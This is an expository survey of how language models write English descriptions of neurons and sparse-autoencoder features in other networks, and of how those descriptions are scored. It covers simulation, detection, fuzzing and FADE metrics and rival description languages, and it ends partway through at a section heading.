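# English descriptions of neurons: how well they fit, and how far they depend on the model that writes them

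## How a neuron gets an English description

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines many numbers from earlier in the network, using weights set by training, and outputs a single number, its activation. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation for every token. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, but nobody chooses what each neuron responds to, so people have to find that out afterwards.

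Researchers used to collect the inputs that strongly activated a neuron and try to name what those inputs had in common. This is feasible for a few dozen neurons, but a large model has far too many. Since 2023, researchers have commonly used a language model to read the inputs and write a short description, such as "days of the week". The model that writes the description is called the explainer, and the model that contains the neuron is called the target model (or, in some papers, the subject model). From the start, researchers have questioned whether an English phrase can capture what a neuron does, and whether the content of the phrase comes from the target model or from the explainer.

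### Neurons and features

Single neurons are hard to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a language model represents more concepts than a layer has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*).

Much of the later work therefore describes features instead. The activations of a whole layer on one token form a list of numbers, a vector, and a feature is a direction in the space of such vectors: a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Researchers usually find these patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum

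$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is that feature's activation on the token. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons in the layer. Training favours accurate reconstruction and limits how many features are active at once. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a small set of active features from a large pool therefore explains the activations on any one token.

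Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons and directions among the things they have called features. A result about neurons need not hold for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, or the reverse, because a neuron is part of the target model, while an SAE feature also depends on how the autoencoder was trained.

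### The forerunner in vision

The first system to write open-ended descriptions of neurons worked on images. Earlier automatic methods picked a label from a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, wanted phrases as specific as "patches of grass near animals", which describes a neuron that ignores grass with no animal nearby. Their system, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions where the neuron is active, and searches for the description $d$ that maximises

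$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions. The first term is high when a person would be likely to use $d$ for these regions. The second counts against phrases that a person might use for any neuron at all, and the weight $\lambda$, set at 0.2, keeps this penalty from producing garbled English. Both probabilities come from models that the team trained on human captions, three for each of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks.

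For neurons in networks it had not seen in training, MILAN's descriptions agreed with human captions better than those from the fixed-list methods. Its similarity scores on four networks ranged from 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for the better of two such methods. But the human captioners, like MILAN, had seen only a few of the images that activated each neuron most strongly, so agreement with them cannot show that a description fits the rest of the neuron's behavior.

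### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to language models and added a test that needs no human captions. If a description is good, someone who has only the description should be able to predict the neuron's activations. They used GPT-4 as the explainer, to write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

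The procedure begins by running text through the target and recording every neuron's activation on every token. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the text consists of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data. For each neuron, the explainer sees only the five excerpts with the highest single activations, or 320 tokens out of some 3.8 million. The selection is this narrow because, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, adding more excerpts brought no significant gain in scores, and including weaker activations made them worse.

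GPT-4 receives the five excerpts as a list of tokens, each with a number representing the neuron's activation. To produce these numbers, the code sets negative activations to zero, scales the rest from 0 to 10, and rounds them to whole numbers. If the neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt picks out the non-zero ones so that they are easier to find among the zeros. GPT-4 then writes a short phrase describing the neuron. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the example of neuron 131 in layer 5, for which the phrase concerned citations.

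Next comes the simulator, again GPT-4 but with no access to the first conversation. It receives the description and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $p$ and the true ones $a$, taken over all tokens of all the excerpts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(p-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (p-\bar p)^2}} .$$

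A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The new excerpts are either all random, or five random ones mixed with five that activate the neuron strongly. The strongly activating excerpts are included because most neurons are inactive most of the time (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, course notes), and a few random excerpts may not contain any token on which the neuron fires. Tests that take less compute, in which a model gives yes-or-no judgements instead of numbers, have since become common.

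Suppose a neuron's five top excerpts contain phrases like "closed on Tuesday" and "the vote on Thursday", and its activation peaks on the weekday each time. The explainer writes "days of the week". The scoring text is "The shop shuts on Monday, not Friday", which has eight tokens if the comma counts as one.

| Token | The | shop | shuts | on | Monday | , | not | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
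| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The true activations average 1.5 and the predictions average 2. Subtracting these averages, multiplying token by token and adding the products gives a numerator of 56. The squared deviations sum to 68 and 96, so $r = 56/\sqrt{68 \times 96} \approx 0.69$. If the simulator had predicted 4 and 4 instead of 8 and 8, the score would be the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

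The simulator's prediction for "Friday" is wrong. This neuron activates on a weekday that follows "on", and all five top excerpts had that form, but the explainer did not use this pattern. With the description "days of the week after the word 'on'", a simulator would predict 8 for "Monday" and 0 elsewhere, and the score would rise to 0.97. The description "the word Monday" leads to the same predictions on this text, so it also scores 0.97. Only other text, with other weekdays in it, can distinguish the two descriptions.

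OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, 6,400 in each of 48 layers, and published every description and score. It reported that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored badly, though over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put that number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI judged most of these high-scoring neurons not very interesting, and Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best were mainly in the early layers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from the release and found an average score of 0.160, even on the mixed excerpts, which include text chosen to make the neuron fire.

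A low score can result from the neuron, the explainer or the simulator, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The neuron may have no short description, because it responds to many things or to something for which people have no word. The explainer may have missed a description that exists; larger explainers did better, and people did better than GPT-4. Or the simulator may have misapplied a sound description. Chen's data show some sign of this last possibility, since a different simulator, given the same descriptions and excerpts, averaged 0.197.

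The procedure remained in use despite discouraging first results, partly because researchers began applying it to SAE features instead of neurons. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of features, still uses a version of it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) lists GPT-4o-mini as the site's default explainer, with descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also available.

### What a description may claim

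OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron described as "full stops". The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. A reader could take the description as a claim about what makes the neuron fire, what its firing causes, or what function it serves in the network, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

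An experimenter can check what makes a neuron fire by running text through the target model and recording the neuron's activations. The simulation score tests only this kind of claim. Checking what the firing causes requires changing the activation and observing the output. What triggers a unit can differ from what it causes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates on text about business and competition but made the model write about war when its activation was forced up. The feature promotes "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars, which explains both observations, though a reader could not guess either one from the other. Across the neurons and SAE features tested, descriptions written from activating text were generally better at identifying what triggers a unit,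 and descriptions written from its influence on output tokens were better at matching what it causes.

A neuron's function is harder to establish, because forcing an activation far above its normal range may produce an effect that never occurs in ordinary use. Harding's 2023 work on representation in language processing offers a standard for claims about function. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarizes it, a pattern of activations must carry information about something, and the system must use that information to perform a task. By this standard, the full-stop neuron counts sentences only if its activations track the number of sentences and some later part of the network uses them to get that number.

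Huang and colleagues tried to test directly whether GPT-2 XL uses neurons as their descriptions suggest, choosing neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", then replaced one neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt names another year. If that neuron supplies the year to the rest of the network, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role. The descriptions may still correctly identify what makes the neurons fire. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure is distributed, and if information about years is spread over many neurons, changing one would have little effect. A score of 0.8 therefore does not show that the network uses a neuron described as "years" to handle information about years.

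### Faithful, plausible, or supplied by the explainer

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. A description of a single neuron is faithful when it is true of the target model's behaviour or computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and on an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks, and that faithfulness comes in degrees. For example, "days of the week" is right about Monday in the invented neuron's text but wrong about Friday.

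An explainer artefact is content in a description that comes from the explainer's own knowledge or habits and not from the target model. When MILAN was shown neurons that responded to brass instruments, which were new to it, it described the instruments as noodle dishes. Language models write plausible English easily, so their artefacts are likely to be subtler. GPT-4 might describe the weekday neuron as responding to "days of the week when people arrange meetings", because weekdays and meetings go together in the text it learned from. The simulator would probably still predict high activations on weekdays, so the score would hardly fall. Because the term refers only to where the content came from, an artefact can still be faithful, meaning correct, by luck.

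Using the same model as explainer and simulator makes the score less reliable. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer could misunderstand a concept, or write in a code that people cannot read, and still score well if the simulator shares the misunderstanding.

Two experiments can expose artefacts. One swaps the explainer but keeps the neuron, the excerpts and the activations the same, so systematic differences between the two sets of descriptions must come from the explainers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for SAE features, using Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers and a fixed model as the scorer. It compared scores more than wording, but the design is the right one. Agreement between explainers proves less than disagreement, because two explainers that learned from much the same text may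 add the same association about meetings.

The other experiment uses the same explainer but changes the model being explained. It builds on work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. If a method produces the same map for the trained and randomised networks, the map cannot be showing what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to SAE features, using one explainer for trained and randomised language models. In many settings, the descriptions scored about equally well.

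It is easy to read too much into that outcome, because a feature in a random network can respond to one particular word, and an explainer that names the word has described the feature faithfully. Swapping the target reveals an artefact only where the activations change and the description stays the same.

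## What English can and cannot say about a neuron

The procedure doesn't require English. An explainer could instead write a logical formula, a weighted list of concepts, or a pattern for a computer to match against text, and researchers have tried all three. The reasons for preferring English are easiest to see by comparing it with the methods that came before it.

Network Dissection, one of the earliest fixed-list methods, can only find concepts for which people have already labelled images in detail (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*). Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a list of 1,105 labelled concepts to study the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. The list lacked concepts that some of these neurons respond to. The entry that best fitted neuron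 106 was "bullring", but the neuron responds to sports fields in general, apart from football fields. For another neuron the best match was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". All three have vertical rails, and the list had no entry for vertical rails.

An explainer that uses English can simply write "vertical rails". It can also express relations and exceptions, as MILAN did with patches of grass near animals, even if no one anticipated needing such a concept.

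People and language models also know English already. A researcher can search OpenAI's published descriptions for the word "citation" without learning a notation, and a language model can act as the simulator without further training. Mu and Andreas proposed a rival language, but they still explained its formulas to readers with English labels such as "gender-sensitive". These advantages would hold for French too. More recently, using better tools, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found the neurons of language models "concisely describable" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

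The freedom to write any description in English also makes it easier for an explainer to add plausible remarks that don't describe the neuron, such as a reason why people hold meetings on weekdays. An explainer limited to 1,105 concepts can't add such remarks, though it can still choose the wrong concept.

### Vague words and graded activations

A neuron can activate strongly or weakly, but most English phrases only sort inputs into those that fit and those that don't. The invented weekday neuron reached 9 on "Monday" after "on" and only 1 on "Friday" elsewhere, but "days of the week" fits both words equally well. Real neurons are graded too. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on describing neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, mentions an example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). This language-model neuron responds strongly to the Titanic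 and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

English has words for degree. "The Titanic, and more weakly other voyages of that era" is a good description, and an explainer could also include numbers. For the weekday neuron it could write "about 9 on a weekday after 'on', 2 on the 'on' itself, 1 on any other weekday", which reproduces the activations in the example text exactly. Numbers make the description longer, though, and may improve it only slightly. On that text, "days of the week after the word 'on'" already scored 0.97, so adding numbers could raise the score by only 0.03.

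Vague terms are harder to deal with. Two simulators may disagree about whether "technology of the period" includes the telegraph, and their scores for the same description will then differ. But the rival languages share this problem, because they are built from words too, and somebody has to judge whether an image shows a snowmobile. Oikarinen and colleagues tested paid online raters on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", and individual answers were still wrong about 13% of the time. Some of these errors are surely due to carelessness rather than vagueness, but they limit the precision of any language whose terms people have to apply.

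### Several roles, or one role badly described

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of the scene network by hand and judged that 31% of them responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A single noun phrase cannot describe such a neuron, but a list or several phrases joined by "or" can. So when a description leaves out a neuron's second role, the cause is often the prompt, which usually asks for something short. Grammar cannot settle whether the inputs really are unrelated, and researchers may have judged this wrongly in the most famous case.

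Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. An introductory article on the forum LessWrong, *what are polysemantic neurons*, explains why people rejected the idea that it represents a single hidden concept. If the neuron represented sleekness, for instance, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it. According to the article, researchers who ran such experiments found that only cats and cars activated it.

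Cammarata, who worked on the original analysis, now believes that it was a misreading. Under the new interpretation, described by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, some flames and rising jets of water also activate it strongly, and soft, rounded shapes suppress it. Another Chinese report, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how the mistake could have arisen. Researchers used to generate an artificial image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Cats and dogs were so common in the training pictures that whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images, whatever the neuron was detecting. The new analysis kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and included a search for what suppressed the neuron most.

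The older and newer accounts of what activates the neuron can't both be right. A common property found after the fact is weak evidence, since any two things have something in common. The V shape is better supported than that because it extends to things that are neither cats nor cars and fits the suppression by wheels and round faces. Scoring "cat faces or car fronts" and "sharp V shapes" on the same large set of images would be a more direct test. Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. DeepTech深科技 notes that the superposition hypothesis has its own theoretical and experimental support. Both comments concern the essay's general claim that networks are much more legible than researchers thought, and this neuron could be a V detector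 even if superposition is common elsewhere.

If the new reading is correct, "cat faces and car fronts" was a bad description, and "sharp V shapes, but not rounded ones" is a better one. The researchers could have written the better description in English from the start if they had had the right set of images. 雷峰网 reports a similar revision for some InceptionV1 neurons that had seemed to mix cars with dogs. They respond to a symmetrical object facing the camera, which is also easy to describe in ordinary words.

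A neuron can also have roles that share no property but are linked by how they developed during training. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each role is close to the one before it, so a sentence about how the roles developed can cover them all, even though no single category does.

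Other neurons have a single effect on the output, even though the topics that activate them seem unrelated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The two topics look arbitrary as a list of triggers, but "adds the word 'John'" covers both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict Mu and Andreas's figure of 31%, because they counted what activates neurons in an image network, not what language-model neurons add to the output.

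### Concepts that have no word

A short English phrase could describe each of these neurons once somebody had understood it, but perhaps no such phrase exists for others. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, which makes interpretability a communication problem. If a network sorts text by a distinction that no human community has needed, the closest existing words will fit only approximately, as "bullring" did.

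Researchers have proposed neologisms, new words that people and models would share. Such a word could name a human concept that people want to teach the model, or a model's concept that people need to learn. It should be general enough to be useful in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. To create one, the researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. One of their new words controls the length of the model's responses, and another makes them more varied.

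These demonstrations show that a new word can steer a model, but people already have words for length and variety. Whether a person can learn a new concept from the machine is more relevant to describing neurons. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a closer test of this by Been Kim, in which chess grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system built by Google DeepMind. They solved puzzles on the board, without verbal explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they could explain some of the ideas, though it is hard to judge how fully they understood them.

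The experiment gives some support to both sides. The grandmasters learned something from examples without anyone first putting it into words, but once they had learned it, they could describe part of it. They were also among the strongest players in the world, and they could check an idea against the better and worse moves in any position. A reader who wants to understand one neuron among 300,000 has neither that expertise nor such a way to check ideas.

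English can describe a concept it has no word for, so the objection is easy to overstate. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which people don't observe directly but derive to model their environment better. There was no word for entropy in 1800, but a writer could have explained the idea to a reader of that time in a few paragraphs with some mathematics. Whether English can describe a concept therefore depends partly on how much text the reader will accept and how much the reader already knows. English fails completely only if no explanation of reasonable length would let a reader predict the neuron's behavior.

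There may well be neurons that English cannot describe, but they are hard to identify. A low simulation score does not prove that a neuron is one of them, and before 2026 one could have cited the cat-and-car neuron as an example. A new word does not describe a neuron by itself, because someone has to introduce it with a definition, which is again an English phrase, or with examples, from which the reader has to work out the pattern just as the explainer does. The word becomes useful later, when people can use it again without repeating the introduction.

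### Phrases that hide a token pattern

A description can also fail by suggesting that a neuron detects something more meaningful than it does. Mu and Andreas found examples in a second network, which takes two sentences and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its neurons makes the answer "contradiction" more likely, and it activates when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not. For example, it fires strongly when the first sentence describes a man working with flowers and the second describes women doing the same.

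An explainer that saw only such pairs might reasonably write "the sentences disagree about someone's gender", which makes the neuron sound like part of a reasoning process. The two descriptions give different predictions for "A man is cooking" followed by "A guy is cooking". These sentences agree about gender, but the word rule predicts that the neuron will fire because "man" is missing from the second.

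In the scene network, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated the neuron (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, the relationship was reversed (−0.60). Mu and Andreas think this is because simple word rules are too crude for the task, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut. A phrase about gender would hide these neurons, which an auditor checking whether the network can be trusted most needs to find.

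English can state the word rule, as the sentence about "man" above does, but a reader of the smoother phrase cannot tell whether the explainer considered that rule and rejected it or never thought of it. A description made only of tokens could not leave this unclear, but it could more easily omit what the tokens have in common. A list of the tokens that activate the "do it yourself" neuron, for example, would be accurate but would not show why they belong together.

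### One neuron in six languages

The weekday neuron is simple enough to describe in every language that researchers have proposed. The notation here is simplified.

| Language | Description of the weekday neuron |
|---|---|
| English | days of the week after the word "on" |
| Logical formula | weekday AND follows "on" |
| Weighted sum | 8 × (weekday after "on") + 2 × (the word "on") + 1 × weekday |
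| Token graph | Monday ← on; Tuesday ← on; Wednesday ← on; and so on |
| List of descriptions | 1. dates of events, as in "on Monday"; 2. weekdays mentioned in passing |
| Structured pattern | [word: on] [category: days of the week] |

**Logical formulas.** Mu and Andreas join concepts from their fixed list with AND, OR and NOT. The search begins with single concepts. At each step it extends the ten best formulas so far by one more concept and keeps the ten best results. The measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), the number of places where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds:

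$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{active and true}|}{|\text{active or true}|}.$$

Calling a neuron "active" requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold changes which description fits best. In the example text, the weekday neuron is above zero on "on", "Monday" and "Friday". With a threshold of zero, "weekday" scores 2/3 and "weekday OR the word 'on'" scores 1. With a threshold of 5, only "Monday" counts as active, so "weekday" drops to 1/2 and "weekday AND follows 'on'" scores 1. Either way, the description omits the difference between 9 and 1.

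For the scene network, average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. The formulas still don't match most of the neurons' behaviour. Mu and Andreas compared them with single concepts, not with free English. The formulas are also hard to read. The one for the "bullring" neuron joins eight kinds of place with OR and excludes two more things, and the reader has to work out that this means sports fields. Of four formulas they print for the sentence network, they label the highest-scoring one (0.586) "unclear".

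**Weighted sums.** *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* keeps the numbers that a formula throws away. For every image $x$ and concept $c_i$, the method estimates the probability that the concept is present, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then chooses up to ten concepts and fits weights $w_i$ so that

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range. The sum in the table gives 2, 9 and 1 on the three active tokens and zero elsewhere, which is a perfect fit. It is also a nearly worthless one, because three weights could match almost any three activations. To guard against this, the method fits the weights on 70% of the images and tests them on a separate 20%.

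One of these tests replaces a neuron's real activation inside the network with the predicted one. The weighted sums scored more than three times as high as earlier methods, including MILAN's English descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues later compared descriptions of neurons in two vision models and had human raters judge which images showed the concepts. The weighted sums again did best overall, ahead of English descriptions written by recent language models.

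This is the best evidence against English, but the methods compared differ in more than language. MILAN uses only a neuron's top images, while the weighted sums are fitted to images of every kind, and the tests cover the same range. The simulation also treats an English description as a single concept with a weight of 1, so the description cannot express degree. An explainer that used the whole range of images and wrote "strongly X, weakly Y" might close part of the gap.

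Weighted sums are easier to read than long formulas, but the reader still has to work out what the terms have in common. The sum for one neuron in ResNet-50, an image network, begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and at lower activations the neuron responds to dog-like animals. The neuron may detect sled dogs, but that is the reader's guess until someone tests the neuron on huskies without snow.

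**Token graphs.** *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes language-model neurons without using concepts. Its program takes a text that activates the neuron and cuts it down to the part needed to activate it. It then removes earlier tokens one at a time to see which ones matter, and tries substitutes to find other tokens that work equally well. From the results it builds a branching graph that starts at the token where the neuron fires and runs backwards through the context. A computer can follow the branches to predict activations on new text, and it did so more accurately than two simpler baselines. The comparison did not include English descriptions. One graphics processor was enough to produce graphs for every neuron in a six-layer model. The graph for the weekday neuron has seven short branches and is very clear. A graph for a neuron that responds to a broad topic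 such as shipwrecks would need a branch for every relevant word, and "shipwrecks" would be just one of them.

**Lists of descriptions.** PRISM, a method by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), allows a neuron or feature to have several English descriptions. It gathers texts that activate the neuron or feature, groups them by similarity of meaning, and has a language model describe each group. These lists scored higher than the single descriptions from existing methods, both on overall fit and on how well they captured distinct concepts. A list suits a case like the "Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode" that Tigges and colleagues mention, where a single phrase would probably leave out the tornadoes. But a list can also split one role into several. For neuron 4e:55, grouping by meaning would likely produce "cat faces", "fox faces", "car fronts" and "flames", which are all true but leave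 the reader to notice the V they share.

**Structured patterns.** *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features with patterns that combine exact tokens and categories of meaning. A pattern can match a specific string, the variants of a word or a whole semantic field, and modifiers restrict it to a context or join it to other patterns. The writer has to choose between the word "man" and the category of male people, a choice that an explainer can avoid in fluent English. The reader has to learn a small notation, but in user studies the patterns helped people form accurate expectations of when a feature would activate.

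Of these studies, the one by Boggust and colleagues comes closest to comparing languages alone, though it tested SAE features rather than neurons. Its structured patterns were about as accurate as English descriptions, and were shorter and more consistent. The studies that reported larger gains for other languages also made other changes, such as using more concepts per neuron, taking inputs from the whole activation range, or giving several descriptions instead of one. An explainer writing in English could have used all of these changes.

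## How descriptions are scored

A comparison between two languages or two explainers is only as reliable as the score it uses. Most scores, including the simulation score of Bills and colleagues, test whether someone who has only the description could tell when the neuron fires. They differ in what the scorer sees, what kind of answer the scorer gives and how the answers are turned into a number, and these differences determine which bad descriptions score well.

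### From predicted activations to yes-or-no answers

The simulation score, the correlation between predicted and true activations, is expensive to compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 SAE features on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Simulation would cost $3,600 even in its cheaper form, while tests with yes-or-no answers would cost about $600. They also argue that predicting exact activations adds little for SAE features, because these features are zero on almost every token and a description that correctly predicts where a feature is active already captures most of its behavior.

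EleutherAI, the research group behind that paper, introduced two such tests in 2024. In detection, the scorer receives the description and several whole texts, and judges whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones the description is about. Correct items mark the tokens that activate the feature, while incorrect items mark other tokens chosen at random. The number of tokens marked in an incorrect item is the average number of marks per text.

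Both tests usually report balanced accuracy,

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positive items answered yes} + \text{share of negative items answered no}\right),$$

where the positive items are the activating or correctly marked texts. Guessing gives 0.5. Some pipelines use the scorer's probabilities instead of its answers and report the AUC, the chance that a random positive item gets a higher probability of "yes" than a random negative one.

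EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If half of the activating texts contain "won't", a detection scorer that applies the narrow description strictly will miss that half, and balanced accuracy will drop to 0.75. With the broad description, the scorer will identify every activating text. It would wrongly flag a text like "the bus stop", but the negative items are random texts and few of them contain "stop", so the score will be close to 1. Simulation has the same weakness, and so does fuzzing, since a random mark rarely lands on "stop". EleutherAI tried to find harder negatives by taking texts that activate similar features, but its method did not properly handle features that are active together.

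Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For a feature that activates on "the" in legal documents, the description "legal documents" should do well in detection, which doesn't test which token is responsible, and badly in fuzzing. A description that names a common token but leaves out the context can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection, because the token also occurs in texts that leave the feature inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. However, van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing the least stable of four tests when they varied the set-up, and EleutherAI noticed that its fuzzing scorer mostly failed to recognise wrongly marked texts.

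Two other tests by Paulo and colleagues need no answers from the scorer. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts an activating text when given the description. Embedding scoring turns the description and texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the description than the other texts do. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 for 100,000 features, but neither method agreed well with human ratings.

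### Four measures in place of one

A low score on any of these tests does not show what is wrong. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures so that the pattern of high and low values can help identify the fault.

For clarity, an evaluating model writes new texts that fit the description, and the target model runs on them. If $a_c$ is the activation on one of these texts and $a_n$ the activation on a random natural text, then

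$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right| .$$

The value is 1 if the written texts always activate the neuron more strongly and 0 if they make no difference. Taking the absolute value gives credit to neurons that respond to a concept with low activations.

To score responsiveness, the evaluating model rates natural texts instead of writing its own. Some come from the top of the activation range and others from lower down. The model rates a text 2 if the concept is clearly present, 1 if partly present and 0 if absent. Puri and colleagues discard the texts rated 1 and apply the same formula to the rest. This makes the test easier because it removes most of the texts on which readers would disagree.

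Purity uses the same ratings, but checks whether the strongest activations belong to the concept alone. It is the average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j .$$

Average precision ranks the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each position $j$, $p_j$ is the share of texts so far that show the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts found so far. The score is the sum, over all positions, of $p_j$ times the increase in $r_j$. If only the first and third of three texts show the concept, the score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2/3 \approx 0.83$.

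The last measure, which Puri and colleagues call faithfulness, concerns a neuron's effect on the output. They use the word more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. They multiply the neuron's activation by various factors while the target model writes, and measure the share of continuations that contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the neuron switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, the score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$. The score is zero if no setting increases the share, as with a neuron that suppresses the concept.

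One example is a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" and has the description "belt". The description's clarity is low because the texts that the evaluating model writes from it do not activate the feature. Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that do activate the feature contain the word "belt". In another example, the description captures a feature's main concept but has low purity, which suggests that the feature also responds to something else.

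The choice of measure can change whether SAE features or neurons score higher. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored much higher than neurons on detection and fuzzing. Puri and colleagues compared the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with SAE features from the same layer. The features scored higher on purity (0.69 against 0.61) and slightly higher on responsiveness, but the neurons scored higher on clarity (0.67 against 0.57). According to Puri and colleagues, the descriptions of many SAE features are close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce text that activates the feature.

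They also found low purity in many published descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons, even though the descriptions had high simulation scores. Selecting the top 10% by simulation score barely improved clarity and responsiveness, and it made purity worse. This may be an unusually bad case, because the team that published the descriptions had trained its explainer on descriptions with high simulation scores. But the case is still realistic, since anyone who wants better scores will be tempted to do the same.

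### Formulas that cannot tell broad from right

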